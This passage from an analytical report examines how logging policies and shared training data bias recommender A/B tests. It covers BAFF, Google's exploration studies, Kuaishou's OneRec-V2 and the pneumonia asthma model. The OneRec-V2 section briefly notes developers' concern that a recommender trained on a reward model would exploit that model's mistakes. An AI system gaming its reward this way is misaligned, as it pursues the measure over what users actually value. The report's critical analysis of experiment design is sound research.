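Here τ_exp(ρ) is the difference between the two groups in the test, and τ* is the difference between a platform running entirely on the new system and one running entirely on the old, after users, creators and models have had time to adapt. On the news page, the bias is −0.005 − 0.045 = −0.050.

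This definition covers more than shared training data. For example, creators may not change their work to suit a system that few people use, and a multiplayer game may need more players than a small test group supplies. The idea is close to performative prediction, but it concerns the decision to launch. Zheng and Zhao expect the bias to usually favour the old system, because that system still mostly shapes the conditions in which a small test runs. The simulation of the old model with missing information is a counterexample, so a company can't correct the bias by adding a fixed bonus to every new system's result.

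One paper describes two cases from live experiments. In the first, a company launched a new thumbnail format in its recommendation feed in two phases, for different groups of users. Tests before each launch found no significant effect, but analyses after launch found an improvement. In the second, changes to the goals or weights that a ranking model learns from showed small gains before launch and consistently larger ones afterwards.

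Both cases compare results before and after launch, without a randomised control for adaptation, and Zheng and Zhao give no figures. A change of season, another product update or a different mix of users could have produced the same pattern. In the thumbnail case, Zheng and Zhao also suggest that creators redesigned their pictures. That would be a real benefit of launching, but it would be weak evidence of how models learn from logs. The cases illustrate the definition but do not establish how large the bias usually is.

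### Separating the logs

Training each system only on its own users' data is the obvious remedy, but it leaves each with less data and may hurt a system with a small share of traffic most. In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise in a live advertising system, which picks an advert for each opportunity and bids to show it. The system records a response only when it wins the auction, so the log depends on both the advert it chose and the price it offered.

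Oh and colleagues let a new model handle all the traffic for two days and train on its own results, then froze it as a reference. For the next two days, the new model split the traffic equally with the old one, producing a mixed log. They trained four versions of the new model on different parts of that log and compared them with the reference for three days, giving each of the five models a fifth of the traffic. The aim was to match the reference, so a lower cost per click than the reference's doesn't count as a success.

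| Training data | Cost per click (local currency) | 95% interval | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: own log at full traffic | 19.58 | 13.33–32.16 | 1.19% |
| Whole mixed log | 9.73 | 5.95–20.08 | 3.13% |
| New model's part only | 10.74 | 7.08–16.59 | 2.58% |
| Mixed log, minus cases where the old model bid more | 20.02 | 12.16–34.61 | 1.97% |
| Mixed log, minus large disagreements on advert or bid | 24.94 | 10.78–131.49 | 0.79% |

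The two filtered logs came closest to the reference on both measures, but every interval for cost overlaps the reference's, and the test covered one advertiser on one exchange. The model trained only on the new model's part of the log had no records from the old model, yet it missed the reference by almost as much as the model trained on everything (second and third rows). Less data, different training days, or chance may explain that gap better than the old model's influence does.

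### Dividing the users and the content

Even with separate logs, leakage can occur if both groups can see the same items. Suppose a new system shows an unknown video to enough people for it to become popular. The old system's users will then see it too, and the test will count the discovery in favour of both systems.

An earlier Google study, *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024), closes this route by dividing the content as well as the users. On a short-video platform with billions of users, the researchers randomly assigned each group a percentage of users and the same percentage of videos, and each group could see only its own videos. They often kept all of a creator's videos together, so that one video's success couldn't help that creator's videos in the other group. The matching percentages matter because 5% of users can't explore a whole catalogue as thoroughly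 as all users could, but they can explore 5% of it that thoroughly.

One group used the ordinary recommender. The other used a version that also reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Su and colleagues measured the effect by counting how many videos succeeded after leaving the reserved places. A video left once it had received a set number of positive responses, so the extra exposure itself did not add to the count.

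The number of videos that received more than 100 further positive responses within a week rose by 119.4%, and the number with more than 1,000 rose by 58.5%. Over three months, the number with more than 10,000 rose by 48.2%, and the number with more than 10 million by 53.8%. The ordinary recommender had evidently been missing videos with very wide appeal as well as videos for small audiences. The weekly gap widened over time, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the exploring group making more videos that succeeded. A simulation with a fixed catalogue would not have captured the creators' response.

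These counts don't establish that viewers were better off, since time spent on a new video may replace time spent on an old one. Su and colleagues therefore ran a four-week experiment that hid a random part of the catalogue from each user. Fewer people had a satisfying experience on a given day, as estimated by a model trained on survey answers. The drop grew as the experiment went on and was larger when more of the catalogue was hidden.

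They infer from this that exploration improves long-term satisfaction by adding to the supply of successful videos. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because hiding videos at random also removes established favourites, and losing those may reduce satisfaction more than gaining an equal number of new successes raises it. The content test also gave each group only a small part of the catalogue, where good videos may have been scarcer than on the full platform.

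### Does a less biased log train a better model?

Another experiment in the same study addresses this question more directly, because it changes the logging policy and keeps the live system the same. One group of users used the ordinary system, and another used a system that recommended uncertain videos more often. Su and colleagues trained one model on each group's log, then ran each model in the ordinary system, without exploration, for a new group of users.

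The model trained on the exploring system's log produced significantly higher user satisfaction, and its advantage kept growing over three months. Its predictions were also less uncertain. Since neither model explored when serving the further groups, the difference must have come from what the models had learned. This is strong evidence that the old policy's narrow log had been limiting a real recommender, and that a one- or two-week test would have underestimated the loss.

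The effects of exploration depend heavily on how much is done. Su and colleagues also tested a milder method that adds random variation to each video's predicted score, with more variation where the model is less certain. In a test that divided users and content, this method raised the number of videos passing 100 further positive responses in a week by 5.33%, compared with 119.4% for the reserved places. In an ordinary six-week A/B test, it raised the number of topics on which a user responded positively by 1.25%, and satisfaction rose too.

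More recent field experiments have addressed related questions with different designs. Kuaishou's live trial of ConAlign, which learns from random insertions, tested a new model design together with the random data. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week Netflix experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. The experiment randomly replaced some recommendations with titles from a chosen category, such as films or unscripted programmes, to check whether a model fitted to ordinary logs had correctly estimated the effect of recommending a title. This is a policy-shift test, but the shifts were about as large as those in Netflix's routine experiments, so the results don't show how well the model would perform under a radically different recommender.

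### Direct feedback in OneRec-V2

Kuaishou has also tested whether a recommender should learn from a reward model or directly from what users do. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that, like TIGER, recommends an item by predicting its tokens. Its developers worried that a recommender trained on a reward model's scores would exploit that model's mistakes.

Their direct method compares how long a user watched a video with how long she had watched earlier videos of similar length. The top quarter of viewings in each training batch count as successes, an explicit "dislike" counts as a failure, and the rest are left out of training. The developers tested this method, a reward model that combines several goals, and a mixture of the two. All figures below are changes relative to the previous system, OneRec-V1.

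| Measure | Reward model | Direct feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app, Kuaishou | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Time in the app, Kuaishou Lite | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Likes, Kuaishou | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
| Likes, Kuaishou Lite | +7.798% | +4.008% | +6.267% |
| Comments, Kuaishou | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |
| Comments, Kuaishou Lite | +11.284% | +3.958% | +7.002% |

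Direct feedback did best on time in the app, but its lead over the reward model was only 0.03 points on one app and 0.05 on the other, and the report gives no margins of error. The reward model did much better on comments. Each method mainly improved what it rewarded, as the developers observe. All three versions also had a new network design, so the table doesn't show how much either kind of reward contributed to the improvement over OneRec-V1.

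Direct feedback avoids the errors of a reward model, but the platform still influences it. Kuaishou can measure watch time only for videos it chose to show, and it compares them with videos in the user's history, which an earlier recommender picked. If that recommender picked dull videos, a mediocre one will count as a success.

Another experiment in the report shows how much the source of the records matters. The developers trained two versions with the same watch-time rule and about the same number of examples. One learned only from videos shown by the older recommendation system, while the other also learned from videos shown by OneRec, including the test version's own choices. With the first version, comments on Kuaishou fell by 4.982% and the number of videos viewed fell by 0.901%. With the second, comments rose by 6.392% and the number of videos viewed rose by 0.716%. Users' reactions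 were equally direct in both cases, but the logging policy differed, and the second version could also learn from reactions to its own mistakes, like the Hopper agent that was allowed to act.

The developers then tested the complete system, using direct feedback alone, on 5% of traffic for one week. Time in the app rose by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite. In a separate group where OneRec-V2 handled every request, likes and comments rose sharply, but views of new videos with little history fell by 44.7% and 36.7% on the two apps, which the developers call a critical challenge. If Google's results apply here, the harm to users could take months to appear.

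### What a short test can miss

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, know about such delayed effects. It cites a survey of 13 organisations, which found that most experiments last two weeks or less. The experts agreed that an effect rarely switches between positive and negative after a test ends. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases.

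This agreement suggests that short experiments are usually long enough, but it doesn't rule out bias from shared logs. If the models for both groups keep training on the same data, the results at two weeks and two months can agree and both be wrong. The exceptions, where short and long results differ, tend to involve content quality. When Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months.

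Longer tests are also hard to interpret. Netflix sometimes keeps a small group of users on an old recommender while everyone else receives each improvement. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) uses this design to study changes made in 2025. The design measures the combined effect of all the changes, so it can't isolate the effect of a less biased log. Sigerson and colleagues add that an algorithm can change during a long test even if nobody edits it, because its training data changes.

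Of the evidence in this report, only field experiments let creators, viewers and models all react to a change as they would after a launch. Their weaknesses come largely from being run by companies, which choose what to measure. Time in an app, for example, may rise because people enjoy the app more or find it harder to stop using. Outsiders can't repeat the tests, and Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence about long-term effects remains scarce. Google's three-month comparison of models trained on different logs deserves considerable weight because of its design, but it needs repeating on another platform.

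### The pneumonia model

Sometimes nobody can run the experiment. In the mid-1990s, US researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one model learned the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

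The pattern was real, but following it would have been dangerous. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues explain that this treatment lowered their risk below the average. Caruana's later *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing problems sooner and seek help earlier. The records reflected the risk after all this care, but hospitals needed to know the risk without it.

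The doctors were the equivalent of a platform's logging policy. Few patients with asthma went home, so the log lacked overlap in the cases that mattered. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer type of model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others from the same log. It learned the same rule about asthma but still predicted deaths more accurately than the four other methods they compared.

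The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the team chose a simpler model for use with patients. Although the team could have corrected the networks' treatment of asthma, it worried more that nobody could read the networks to find similar rules, such as one that rated pregnant women as low-risk because they too had received extra care. In the newer model, whose parts doctors can inspect, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that extra care is again the reason.

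A news site can swap two articles to find out which is better, but a hospital can't ethically send high-risk patients home at random, so the pneumonia team had to rely on medical knowledge. That worked for asthma because doctors already knew it was dangerous, whereas a platform seldom knows in advance which videos people would like.

If hospitals had followed the asthma rule, later deaths would at least have exposed the error. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* explains that other medical models can do harm without becoming less accurate. If doctors withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to do badly, the prediction can come true, as with the bank's forecast of default. A useful model can also look inaccurate, as *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* points out. If a model correctly warns of septic shock and doctors then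 prevent it, the warning can look like a false alarm.
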